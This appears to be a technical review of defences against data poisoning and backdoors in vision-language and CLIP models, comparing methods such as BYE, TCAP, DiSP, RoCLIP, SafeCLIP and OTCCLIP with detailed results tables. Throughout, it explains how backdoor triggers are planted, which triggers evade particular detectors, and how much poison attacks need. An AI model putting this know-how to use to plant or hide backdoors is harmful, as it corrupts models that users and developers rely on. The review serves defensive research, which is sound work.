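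BYE averages each sample's entropy over the layers it has kept, fits a second two-part mixture to these averages, and deletes the samples in the lower-entropy group. The defender then fine-tunes on the remaining samples.

BYE's results depend heavily on which layers it uses. When Rong and colleagues kept every layer, more than half of the samples BYE deleted were clean. When they raised the minimum index to 3.0, no layer qualified. They chose 2.0 after comparing results on data where they knew which samples were poisoned, a check that a real defender could not repeat.

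The final cut-off also has to come from the data. Rong and colleagues tested a fixed cut-off, deleting every sample with an entropy below 4.5, and scored the result by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of deleted samples that were poisoned). Across two models and four datasets, F1 ranged from 27 to 72 with the fixed cut-off and from 87 to nearly 100 with the fitted mixture. K-means, a simpler clustering method, did about as well as the mixture. The right cut-off evidently depends on the model and the task, so BYE needs the entropy distribution of the whole dataset before it can classify any sample.

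### Results with a black square

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (8 billion), using four datasets. ScienceQA contains questions about science, IconQA about abstract diagrams and RSVQA about satellite images, while Flickr30k contains image captions. ScienceQA has 6,218 training samples, and the others have 10,000 each. In each dataset, 10% of the samples carried the black square and the answer "Backdoor Attack!".

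| Model and dataset | Recall | ASR without defence | ASR with BYE | Clean score without defence | Clean score with BYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 94.7% | 97.3% | 0.05% | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 86.4% | 87.9% | 0% | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 80.3% | 82.8% | 1.4% | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0% | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.9% | 97.1% | 9.0% | 91.5 | 92.1 |
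| InternVL, IconQA | 91.0% | 92.1% | 6.9% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 82.0% | 76.6% | 12.4% | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| InternVL, RSVQA | 99.8% | 99.8% | 7.2% | 65.2 | 66.1 |

The clean score is accuracy, except on Flickr30k, where it is CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human ones. Judging by the reported precision, BYE deleted less than 1% of the clean samples in every case. TraceGuard deleted an average of 5.4%, but against different attacks and mostly at other poisoning rates.

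High recall did not always go with a low ASR. BYE missed nearly 200 of the 1,000 poisoned captions in LLaVA's Flickr30k data, yet the attack worked only 1.4% of the time after retraining. The missed captions made up about 2% of the remaining data, and *BackdoorVLM*'s results also suggest that a small patch needs more than that to work. On RSVQA with InternVL, BYE missed only about two poisoned samples in nearly 10,000, which are unlikely to explain why the attack still worked 7.2% of the time.

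BYE also worked against some variations of the patch on ScienceQA. With a patch at a random position, a checkerboard patch, or several patches spread over a grid, the ASR stayed below 1.2%. BYE deleted more clean samples with the checkerboard and the spread-out patches, and about a fifth of the samples it deleted in those tests were clean.

### Triggers without a location

All of these triggers occupy small areas of the image. An attacker can also alter the whole image by blending in a faint second picture, warping the image slightly or changing its frequencies. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) argue in *TCAP* that such triggers leave no small region for attention to collapse onto.

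Let $\alpha$ be the share of total attention that goes to the image, and let $S$ be the set of image tokens that contain the trigger. If the model puts all its image attention on the trigger, the entropy cannot exceed roughly

$$\alpha\log\frac{|S|}{\alpha}$$

For a patch trigger, $|S|$ is only a few tokens, so the bound is low. When the trigger covers the whole image, $|S|$ equals $T$, and the bound is as high as for any clean image. The bound then allows the poisoned image's entropy to be high but doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues found that entropy was sometimes higher on such poisoned images than on clean ones.

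They tested BYE on ScienceQA, again with 10% poison, using InternVL2.5 and two newer models. On InternVL2.5, BYE caught 96% of the poison when the trigger was a patch, which agrees with Rong and colleagues' result. It caught none with a blended trigger, and between 5% and 12% when the trigger was a warped image, a wave pattern or a change in frequencies.

BYE performed poorly on the newer models even when the trigger was a patch. On LLaVA-NeXT, it caught 7% of the patched samples. On Qwen3-VL, it caught nearly all of them, but the reported precision implies that it also deleted about 65% of the clean data. Liu and colleagues, who ran these tests, offer a competing method, so their results call for some caution. However, they replicated BYE successfully on InternVL2.5, which makes it less likely that they ran it badly. Newer models may not concentrate their attention on a trigger the way older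 ones do.

In the worst case, with a blended trigger on LLaVA-NeXT, BYE deleted almost every clean ScienceQA sample and kept about 530 of the 622 poisoned ones. The model retrained on the remaining data answered no clean question correctly and gave the attacker's answer every time. BYE always deletes the group with lower entropy, so if a trigger raises entropy, BYE deletes the clean samples and keeps the poisoned ones.

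BYE may also miss triggers in the text, because it measures only attention to the image, and a phrase in the question need not change how that attention is distributed. *BackdoorVLM* showed that text triggers also need less poisoned data than image patches do.

TCAP, Liu and colleagues' alternative, measures how much total attention each head gives to the system instructions, the image and the user's question, regardless of where in the image the attention falls. In a backdoored model, a few heads in the later layers move attention from the instructions to the part with the trigger, and a few others do the reverse. The instructions are the same for every sample, so TCAP looks for unusual shifts in their share of attention. It picks the ten heads that separate the samples most clearly and combines their votes on each sample, weighted by each head's estimated reliability.

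TCAP caught 70% to 100% of the poisoned samples across the same three models and five triggers, and at least 87% of what it deleted was poisoned. It also caught every sample with "Hello!" added to the question. But it is sensitive to its settings. With six heads instead of ten, recall on the wave pattern fell from 82% to 1%. Like BYE, TCAP requires a model already fine-tuned on the poisoned data.

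### Rewriting answers with a diffusion language model

Most vision-language models write an answer from left to right. A multimodal diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called mask tokens, and fills them in over several steps. During training, it sees answers with a random portion masked and learns to restore them:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\Psi\left(y_i\mid I,x,\tilde y\right)\right]$$

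Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y$ the correct answer and $\tilde y$ the same answer with the positions in $M$ masked. The number $r$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the answer is masked. Dividing by $r$ keeps lightly masked answers from counting too little. Wan and colleagues found that standard data poisoning works on these models too.

DiSP relies on a diffusion model's ability to write a sensible answer even when the defender replaces some image tokens with mask tokens. If the masked tokens include the ones that activate the backdoor, the compromised model answers normally even though the rest of the poisoned image is there. Finding those tokens is difficult because the defender doesn't know the trigger.

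### Finding the tokens that drive the answer

Wan and colleagues give the compromised model an image and a question, mask the whole answer, and look at the model's first predictions. A backdoored model tends to be confident in the attacker's answer even at this stage. DiSP estimates how much masking each image token individually would change these predictions.

Let $p$ be the vector of probabilities that the model gives to the possible words at one position. For image token $i$, let $\Delta e_i$ be the difference between its vector and the mask token's vector, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the word scores (the logits, from which the model computes $p$) with respect to that token's vector. The saliency of the token is

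$$s_i=\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i\,\Delta e_i,\qquad F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$$

and DiSP adds this up over the positions in the answer. The product $J_i\Delta e_i$ estimates how far masking the token would shift each word's score. The matrix $F$, the Fisher information, converts those shifts into a change in the probabilities. Wan and colleagues derive the formula from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small shift, its constant and linear terms are zero, so the quadratic term is the first that counts.

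Suppose a trigger makes the model describe a dog as a boat, and only those two words are possible. The model gives "boat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. The formula then reduces to $0.5\times 0.9\times 0.1\times d^2$, where $d$ is how much masking a token would change the gap between the two words' scores. If $d$ is 4 for a token on the trigger, that token's saliency is $0.5\times 0.09\times 16=0.72$. If $d$ is 0.5 for a patch of sky, its saliency is about 0.01.

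Replacing a whole token can be too large a change for the formula to estimate accurately. For a shift that lowers the score of "boat" relative to "dog" by 4, the exact KL divergence is about 1.45, twice the estimate. The error is less serious because DiSP uses the estimates only to rank the tokens within one image.

Calculating every derivative would be too slow. DiSP draws random vectors $q^{(j)}$ whose covariance is $F$, multiplies each with the word scores to get a single number, and passes that number back through the network to obtain a gradient $g_i^{(j)}$ for every image token. With $m$ such vectors, the estimate is

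$$\hat s_i=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\langle g_i^{(j)},\Delta e_i\right\rangle^2$$

whose average value is exactly $s_i$. One backward pass per random vector covers all the image tokens at once. To save more time, DiSP keeps only the highest-scoring words at each position.

DiSP then masks a fixed share of the image tokens, those with the highest saliency, and keeps them masked while the compromised model writes a new answer. It pairs this answer with the original, unmasked image in a new dataset. For example, if the attacker labelled a dog photograph containing the trigger as a boat, the photograph keeps the trigger but now has an answer about a dog. DiSP doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so it does this for every sample and then fine-tunes the compromised model on the new dataset.

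### DiSP's results

Wan and colleagues ran small experiments. For two of the attacks, they used 1,000 examples from an image-description dataset and poisoned 20% of them with a black patch of 20 by 20 pixels. One attack made the model refuse to answer, and the other made it put a fixed marker before its answer. For the attack that turns dogs into boats, they used 500 photographs of dogs. They trained only the projection layer, or projector, of two models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa. On LaViDa, the dog-to-boat attack needed 40% poison to work reliably.

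The table gives each defence's ASR in percent. "Perfect filter" means that Wan and colleagues removed every poisoned sample, using labels that a real defender would not have, and then retrained on the rest.

| Model and attack | No defence | Random removal of 20% | Pruning 30% of weights | Perfect filter | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V, refusal | 98.5 | 100 | 82.0 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaDA-V, inserted marker | 92.5 | 91.5 | 15.0 | 74.5 | 0.5 |
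| LLaDA-V, dog to boat | 94.5 | 91.5 | 39.0 | 78.5 | 0.5 |
| LaViDa, refusal | 93.5 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 59.5 | 1.5 |
| LaViDa, inserted marker | 93.5 | 93.0 | 83.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LaViDa, dog to boat | 90.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 26.0 | 1.0 |

Each test used 200 triggered images, so an ASR of 0.5% means one attack succeeded. LLaDA-V's accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, hardly changed, going from 48.4% to 49.4% for the refusal attack, from 49.6% to 49.2% for the inserted marker and from 47.2% to 47.6% for the boat attack. The average over six benchmarks changed by at most 0.25 points.

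This result depends on the saliency scores. When Wan and colleagues masked random tokens instead, or had the model answer again without masking any, the ASR stayed at 88% or higher. DiSP also cut the ASR to 0.5% or less when the trigger was a noise patch, patches in all four corners or a picture blended into the whole image. BYE failed on this last kind of trigger, although Wan and colleagues tested a different model.

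A defender facing an unknown attack would have to guess what share of tokens to mask, which is a weak point. Wan and colleagues masked 30% for LLaDA-V and 50% for LaViDa. Masking too few tokens leaves the trigger active, and masking too many removes the content of the image. LLaDA-V kept about 90% of its MMMU accuracy with 45% masked, but with around 75% masked it began refusing to answer even without a trigger, so a model trained on the rewritten data would learn to refuse.

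Rewriting may also do more harm than the benchmarks suggest. Before the experiments, Wan and colleagues replaced the original answers in their datasets with answers generated by LLaDA-V, to match the models' style. DiSP then replaced these with other model-written answers, so little was lost. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its radiologists' reports would lose much more, because DiSP would overwrite every report with the model's own attempt, made with a third or half of the image tokens masked. MMMU and the other benchmarks measure general ability, which training a projector on 1,000 examples would barely affect. They don't measure whether the model learned what the new data was meant to teach.

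A defender could limit this loss by rewriting only suspicious answers. *BYORn*, a fine-tuning method for ordinary vision-language models, replaces answers during training if they seem implausible for the image.

### Why removing all the poison did not remove the backdoor

The perfect filter's results look like a strong case against filtering. Even with every poisoned sample removed, the attacks on LLaDA-V still worked 74.5% to 95% of the time. Wan and colleagues included this filter as a stand-in for BYE, which depends on left-to-right generation and so cannot run directly on a diffusion model. They present it as the upper limit of what such a filter could do.

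A model trained only on clean data could not behave like this. Wan and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA-V on a fully clean dataset, and its ASR was 0% for all three attacks. Fine-tuning the original LLaDA-V on the data left by a perfect filter should give about the same result, because the model could not learn from clean data to associate a black patch with a particular marker.

The retraining must therefore have started from the compromised model, though neither the paper nor its appendix states this for the filter or gives the number of epochs (passes through the data). DiSP's algorithm explicitly continues fine-tuning from the compromised weights, and the filter was presumably treated the same way. On this reading, the experiment measured whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor the model has already learned. It usually doesn't, as the clean fine-tuning tests on LLaVA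 described earlier also showed.

This is unsurprising given the loss function. Suppose the compromised model gives the correct words in clean samples a probability of 0.9 on average. The loss per word is $-\log 0.9\approx 0.1$, so training changes the model only slightly. None of the remaining images contains the trigger, so no term in the loss penalises the attacker's answer, and the backdoor disappears only if the updates happen to disturb it.

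Rewriting restores the missing term. The compromised model is given the dog with the black patch, but the target answer is now "dog", which it assigns a probability of perhaps 0.02. The loss on that word is $-\log 0.02\approx 3.9$, about forty times larger, and reducing it requires the model to stop reacting to the patch. DiSP needed a tenth as many epochs as the attack. It also kept the ASR below 3% when Wan and colleagues raised the poisoning rate in steps from 10% to 50%. They suggest that extra poison helps the defence because each poisoned image becomes another example of how to ignore the trigger.

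In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a related idea for text-only models. After detecting poisoned samples, they train the model to move its outputs on those samples away from the backdoored model's outputs. Their method also depends on keeping the triggered inputs, but it pushes the model away from a bad answer, whereas DiSP supplies a better one.

LaViDa is a partial exception. Training it on the filtered data reduced the success rate of the inserted-marker attack to 0% and that of the boat attack to 26%, so some backdoors do fade without any correction. Wan and colleagues don't explain why the inserted-marker backdoor disappeared in LaViDa but persisted in LLaDA-V.

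This comparison does not show that rewriting beats deletion for a defender who can restart from the original weights, because no experiment in the paper trains the original model on DiSP's rewritten data. Training those weights on perfectly filtered data should already give an ASR near zero and would keep the original clean answers. Rewriting has its clearest advantage when the defender cannot return to the original weights, for instance because later updates have built on the compromised ones. It might also help when a filter misses some of the poison, since the triggered images with corrected answers would compete with the remaining poisoned samples.

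The starting weights may also matter for BYE's own results. Rong and colleagues fine-tune the model again on the cleaned data but do not say which weights they start from. If they continued from the compromised model, that could explain why InternVL kept an ASR of 7% on RSVQA with only about two poisoned samples left. They also used a learning rate five times lower for InternVL than for LLaVA, which would have overwritten less of an existing backdoor. But this is a guess, and LLaVA's near-zero rates are equally consistent with a fresh start.

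### The price of a poisoned training run

After the poisoned run, BYE must pass through the dataset to collect attention maps and then repeat the full fine-tuning run, which roughly doubles the training compute. This is practical with LoRA and 10,000 examples. Rong and colleagues used four graphics cards and three epochs per run. A second full run would require a large amount of additional compute for a CLIP model trained on a web crawl.

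DiSP's second run is short. For LLaDA-V, the attack took 20 epochs, or 40 for dogs and boats, and the repair took about 2 or 4. But DiSP also has to compute saliency scores and generate a new answer for every sample, which takes more computation as the dataset grows and the answers get longer.

The first training run must also succeed in implanting the backdoor. BYE can separate the samples only after the model has learned to attend to the trigger, and DiSP can find the important tokens only after they control the answer. If the first run is too short or trains too few parts of the model, the backdoor may be too weak to detect, and the model could still learn it in a longer final run on the same data. Until the cleaning is finished, the developer has a backdoored model that must not reach users.

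Rong and colleagues list using BYE during training or online adaptation as an unexplored problem, along with continual fine-tuning. Early in training, the model has not yet learned the trigger, so poisoned and clean samples should have similar entropies. By the time the entropies diverge, the model has already learned the backdoor, and deleting the poisoned samples would leave the defender in the same position as someone using Wan and colleagues' perfect filter.

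## Changing which captions CLIP learns from: RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP

RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP try to avoid BYE's timing problem by changing which captions CLIP learns to match with which images as it trains. Before them, researchers had tried to adapt a method from image classification in which the model first learns the backdoor and then unlearns it.

### Why unlearning did not carry over from image classifiers

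In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, because a trigger is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. For six of the nine attacks, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs.

Deleting the samples with the lowest loss does not work well, because some poisoned samples keep a high loss and a few strong attacks need only 50 or 100 samples. Later in training, many clean samples have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap first. If $\ell$ is the loss on one sample and $\gamma$ is a floor, set at 0.5, the early stage minimises

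$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell\right]$$

Once a sample's loss drops below 0.5, its sign in the training objective turns negative, so training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples stay near 0.5, but the model learns poisoned ones so quickly that their loss still falls below it. The method isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, then trains the model to raise the loss on those samples and lower it on the rest. Most of the poisoned samples are still in the training data, but they share a trigger and a target class, so breaking the link between the two in a few samples weakens it in all of them. Isolating 1% was enough even when half the data was poisoned.

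Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) adapted this to CLIP in *CleanCLIP*, a paper better known for its method of repairing trained models. They trained on 3 million image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They scored every pair with OpenAI's released CLIP model, rather than by early loss, and treated the 10,000 pairs with the lowest image-caption similarity as poisoned. During training, they pushed the similarity of those pairs towards zero and applied the usual contrastive loss to the rest.

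With the defence, the ASR fell only from 99.94% to 99.89% for a patch trigger and from 99.45% to 99.41% for a blended trigger. For a label-consistent, or clean-label, attack, the ASR rose from 83.6% to 88.2%.

Bansal and colleagues blame the samples their detector missed. The detector found 65% of the patched pairs, 54% of the blended ones and only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent ones, whose captions match their images. About 530 patched pairs remained, and in a separate experiment 75 were enough for an attack success rate of 95%. They also note that defences for classifiers assume a small, fixed set of classes, while captions can contain any text.

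The unlearning step may also have been weak. Only about 970 of the 10,000 pairs it acted on in the patch test were poisoned. The penalty also stops once the similarity reaches zero, whereas the original method keeps raising the loss. Because Bansal and colleagues replaced the loss floor with an outside model, their result does not rule out the original way of isolating samples. That approach would need some redesign, because a contrastive loss depends on the other pairs in the batch, so a floor of 0.5 would not mean the same thing from one batch to the next.

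They tried one signal from the poisoned model itself. The similarity of poisoned pairs rose faster than that of clean pairs, so they treated the 5,000 most similar pairs at the eighth epoch as poisoned. This caught 368 of 1,000 blended samples, and the ASR was still 98.5%. No single epoch was best for detection, because later epochs worked for a model trained with 75 poisoned samples but not for one trained with 1,000.

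### RoCLIP replaces every caption from time to time

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, gave up on finding the poison. Their method, RoCLIP, keeps a pool of caption vectors about 2% the size of the dataset. In every third epoch, it ignores each image's own caption and pairs the image with the closest one in the pool $P$:

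$$z^t_{\mathrm{nn}(j)}=\arg\min_{z\in P}\left\lVert z^x_j-z\right\rVert_2$$

The contrastive loss then treats this caption as the correct one. After each batch, its captions replace the oldest ones in the pool.

When the patched dog with the banana caption comes up in such an epoch, the image encoder may still place it among other dogs. The closest caption in the pool is then probably about a dog, so the model doesn't learn to link the image with "banana". A clean photo of a dog also gets a caption about some dog, which is less accurate than its own but usually not wrong.

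In the other two of every three epochs, the model trains on the original captions, including the false ones. Yang and colleagues do this because the matches are unreliable, especially early in training, and they argue that an attack needs consistent training on the poisoned pairs to succeed. They also crop, recolour and blur the images and swap words in the captions throughout training.

RoCLIP depends on the image and caption in each poisoned pair staying dissimilar for long enough. Yang and colleagues report that the similarity of poisoned pairs grows more slowly than that of clean pairs early in training, which is the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues observed. An experiment in the RoCLIP paper suggests that the difference in similarity depends on the amount of poison. Yang and colleagues knew which pairs were poisoned, so they could calculate how much clean data a filter would lose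 if it deleted the least similar pairs at the first epoch until 75% of the poison was gone. At a poisoning rate of 0.005%, it would lose 16% of the clean pairs. At 0.1%, it would lose 98%, which is worse than deleting pairs at random, because a quarter of the poisoned pairs were already more similar than 98% of the clean ones.

The 2023 results come from small models. Yang and colleagues trained on 1 million pairs from CC3M. One attack paired each of 16 photographs with 50 false captions (0.005% of the data per photograph) so that the model would misclassify that photograph. It succeeded on 15 of them without a defence and on two with RoCLIP. In another attack, which put a patch on 150 images, RoCLIP reduced the ASR from 78% to 0%.

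Yang and colleagues measured clean performance by zero-shot accuracy, where CLIP matches images to label descriptions, and by linear-probe accuracy, where a simple classifier is trained on the image vectors alone. Averaged over ten datasets, zero-shot accuracy fell from 10.4% to 9.3% and linear-probe accuracy rose from 48.8% to 54.7%. Against heavier poisoning, they replaced the captions every second epoch. The targeted attack then failed completely at poisoning rates up to 0.5%, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21%, compared with 30% for the milder setting and 35% for ordinary CLIP.

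Much of the protection came from altering the images and captions rather than from the pool. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, the alterations alone cut the patch's ASR from 42% to 0.3%, possibly because random cropping often removes a patch in the corner. They also gave better linear-probe accuracy than the full method. The pool mattered more for the targeted attack, which still worked 12.5% of the time with the alterations alone but never with the pool.

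### SafeCLIP warms up before it trusts its own score

The same team's second defence, SafeCLIP, does try to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. In *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023, published at ICML 2024), Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman found that after one epoch of ordinary training with 0.01% poison, similarity no longer distinguished the two. The encoder therefore has to learn enough to judge captions before it trains on them in earnest.

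SafeCLIP does this with a warm-up of six epochs. During the first five, the image encoder learns only from images and the text encoder only from text. Each encoder learns to give similar vectors to similar inputs, such as two images of dogs or two sentences about bananas. The model doesn't train on images paired with their captions in these epochs, so it cannot learn a false pairing. Patched images could still end up with similar vectors because of their patch. To discourage this, SafeCLIP pulls the vector of an altered image towards that of the original image's nearest neighbour in a pool of other images.

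In the sixth epoch, the model trains on all the pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This roughly lines up the large groups of images and captions, so dog images move closer to dog captions. The patched dog image moves with the other dog images and stays far from its banana caption.

SafeCLIP then fits a mixture of two bell curves to the similarities of all the pairs. A pair joins the safe set if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9, and every other pair counts as risky. From then on, training minimises

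$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unimodal}}(D_{\text{risky}})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}})$$

SafeCLIP trains the model to match images with captions using only the safe pairs. It still uses the risky images to train the image encoder and the risky captions to train the text encoder, but separately. After each epoch, it scores the pairs again and chooses a new safe set that is 1% larger.

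Too little or too much warm-up lets more poisoned pairs into the first safe set. In a test with a targeted attack, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the set under the standard recipe. Skipping the sixth epoch, which uses a low learning rate, raised this to 12.3% because images and captions were not yet comparable. Running two such epochs raised it to 6.8% because the model had started to learn the poison. The learning rate mattered less, and a rate ten times higher still gave an ASR of 0%.

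The threshold of 0.9 is strict, and on 1 million pairs the first safe set contained only 11% of the data. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised this to 45% but made the poisoning rate in the safe set 17 times higher. Raising it to 0.95 removed all the poison but left less than 1% of COCO. Yang and colleagues chose 0.9 using data in which they knew the poisoned pairs, but they then used it for every dataset and attack.

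On the full CC3M dataset, with poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.15%, SafeCLIP cut the ASR of five attacks from between 58% and 100% to at most 0.3%. Its average zero-shot accuracy was 0.9 points higher than ordinary CLIP's. RoCLIP, in its stronger setting, stopped the same attacks but lost 9.7 points of accuracy. It also trained for half as many epochs, as its developers recommend, because longer training makes the attacks more successful.

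SafeCLIP can handle only a limited amount of poisoned data. Yang and colleagues state that when 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, the warm-up could not separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, although a patch attack at that rate on COCO still failed.

### OTCCLIP compares regions with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both reduce each image to one vector and each caption to another. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, September 2025) argues that this hides small inconsistencies between image and caption. Its method, OTCCLIP, replaces every caption with one from a pool, as RoCLIP does, but compares parts of the image with individual words.

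Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from several sources to several destinations as cheaply as possible. Here the sources are regions of the image and the destinations are words. Let $S_{uv}$ be the similarity of region $u$ and word $v$, and let the cost of matching them be $C_{uv}=1-S_{uv}$. The best plan $T$ solves

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\;\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v T_{uv}=k_u,\;\;\sum_u T_{uv}=q_v$$

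where $k_u$ is the weight of each region and $q_v$ the weight of each word. The constraints mean that every region and every word must be matched with something.

In this example, a photograph has two regions, a dog and some sand, and the pool has two captions, "dog, sand" and "yellow banana". Each region and each word has a weight of one half. The costs are as follows.

| Region | "dog" | "sand" | "yellow" | "banana" |
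|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sand | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For the first caption, the lowest-cost plan matches the dog with "dog" and the sand with "sand", at a cost of $0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.2=0.15$. For the second, it matches the sand with "yellow" and the dog with "banana", at a cost of $0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.9=0.70$. The sand looks a little yellow, but "banana" must also be matched with something. OTCCLIP subtracts each cost from 1, giving scores of 0.85 and 0.30, and picks the first caption.

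This may also limit the influence of a small trigger. If an encoder divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid of equally weighted regions, a trigger inside one region accounts for only about 2% of the plan. The protection is imperfect because a deep encoder can let the trigger affect other regions' vectors.

Solving the transport problem exactly for every image and all 10,000 captions in the pool would take too long, so OTCCLIP uses the Sinkhorn method. This method adds an entropy term to the objective, which allows a short series of row and column adjustments to find an approximate plan. OTCCLIP replaces captions every second epoch. Two other losses, also based on transport, align image regions with the words of the chosen caption and preserve the relations among regions and among words.

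Zhang and colleagues compared the three defences on 1 million pairs. The accuracies are averages over ten datasets, and all the figures are percentages.

| Method | ASR, targeted | ASR, patch | ASR, blended | Zero-shot accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.8 | 93.3 | 99.3 | 10.4 | 48.8 |
| RoCLIP | 56.3 | 11.7 | 23.7 | 9.3 | 54.7 |
| SafeCLIP | 6.3 | 0 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 51.3 |
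| OTCCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 13.1 | 56.7 |

OTCCLIP has the best results on both counts, but the comparison is not fully controlled. Yang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0% for RoCLIP and SafeCLIP in all three of these attacks on a dataset of the same size. The poisoning rate could explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues give it inconsistently, as 0.05% for the targeted attack in one sentence and 0.5% a few lines later. The accuracies of ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP match those in the RoCLIP paper on every dataset, so they probably come from that paper and not from a new run. Those models trained for 24 epochs, while OTCCLIP trained for 32.

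An ablation gives a cleaner estimate of what optimal transport adds. When Zhang and colleagues went back to matching whole images with whole captions and changed nothing else, the targeted ASR rose from 0% to 12.5%, and zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.9% to 36.5%. If they used 16 target images, as the earlier papers did, the rise in ASR amounts to two images.

OTCCLIP took 2 hours and 7 minutes per epoch, compared with 1 hour and 23 minutes for RoCLIP and more than 4 hours for SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP had reported a much smaller overhead, about 30% more training time than ordinary CLIP.

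### Scoring with an encoder that is still learning

The methods make different choices about the score, the threshold and the action.

| Method | Score | Threshold | Action | When it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Training loss | Lowest 1% | Unlearn | Once, after the early stage |
| RoCLIP | Distance from image to pool captions | None | Replace every caption | Every second or third epoch |
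| SafeCLIP | Similarity of image and caption | Probability of 0.9, then a growing quota | Train image and caption separately | Every epoch |
| OTCCLIP | Transport cost | None | Replace every caption | Every second epoch |

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP have no threshold, so they avoid the hardest decision, which is judging which pairs are poisoned. Because they treat all pairs alike, a partly trained encoder can't cause them to mistake a clean pair for a poisoned one. However, every clean image periodically loses its real caption, and the model trains on every poisoned image with its false caption in the epochs between.

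SafeCLIP classifies each pair as safe or risky, but it can revise that decision during training. A poisoned pair that enters the safe set can be removed at the next scoring, and a clean pair that looked risky can enter later as the encoder improves. Neither correction is possible after a filter has deleted the data. To save time, Yang and colleagues rescored only the most similar 30% of pairs from the previous epoch and found about as little poison in the safe set as with full rescoring.

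The quota is less reassuring because the safe set grows after every epoch whether or not the remaining pairs look any safer. With enough training, it must eventually include poisoned pairs. In Yang and colleagues' longest run, of 64 epochs, the safe set reached 80% of the data and the ASR was still 0%.

The warm-up is the most useful of these techniques for purifying data during training, because it gives the encoder some ability to tell clean pairs from poisoned ones before the poison can do much harm. But SafeCLIP makes six passes through the data before the first split, so it needs nearly the whole dataset from the start.

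### The 2026 comparison with filtering

In September 2026, Li and colleagues included RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, but not OTCCLIP, in their tests of TraceGuard. Each cell below gives the reduction in the attack metric, then the change in clean performance, both in percentage points relative to an undefended model.

| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Poison | 20.76 / −58.99 | 19.81 / −74.50 | 19.81 / −0.49 |
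| Patch | 15.38 / −14.89 | −75.00 / −51.35 | 37.50 / +3.78 |
| Targeted | 0 / −12.97 | 12.50 / −76.76 | 100 / +1.08 |
| BadCLIP | 0 / +25.46 | 0.06 / −2.56 | 69.72 / +0.28 |
| BadCLIP++ | 85.40 / −5.20 | 64.40 / −25.20 | 88.20 / −2.40 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 92.92 / −17.80 | 4.57 / −55.43 | −0.92 / −1.19 |

The attack metric for MM-Poison is how often the attacker's target class appears among a model's top five results. All three defences reduced this rate by about 20 points, but RoCLIP lost 59 points of clean performance, while TraceGuard lost half a point. After such a large loss, the RoCLIP model may resist the attack simply because it no longer matches images and text well.

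This comparison is independent of RoCLIP's and SafeCLIP's developers but not of TraceGuard's. Li and colleagues say they used official code and recommended settings where these existed, but the conditions were very different from those of the original papers. Ordinary CLIP averaged about 10% zero-shot accuracy in the RoCLIP paper, so a loss of 59 points would have been impossible there. Most of these attacks also used only 100,000 pairs from CC3M. In SafeCLIP's own tests, the first safe set contained 18% of the full CC3M but only 6% of a subset that small, which leaves the model few captions to learn from. The patch and targeted results change in such large steps that they are probably based on a handful of test cases.

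Even with these reservations, the losses are large and frequent enough that a developer who can filter the whole dataset beforehand has little reason to choose RoCLIP for most of these attacks. The exception is ToxicTextCLIP, which TraceGuard failed to stop. RoCLIP does not have to find the poisoned samples, and it cut the attack's success by 93 points, though it also lowered clean performance by 18 points.

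## Resisting poison during fine-tuning: RobustIT and BYORn

Defending a vision-language model during fine-tuning is easier in one respect than defending CLIP during training from scratch, because the model can already describe pictures and answer questions about them before it sees any untrusted data. SafeCLIP, which trains from scratch, needs six epochs before the defender can use its encoders to judge captions.

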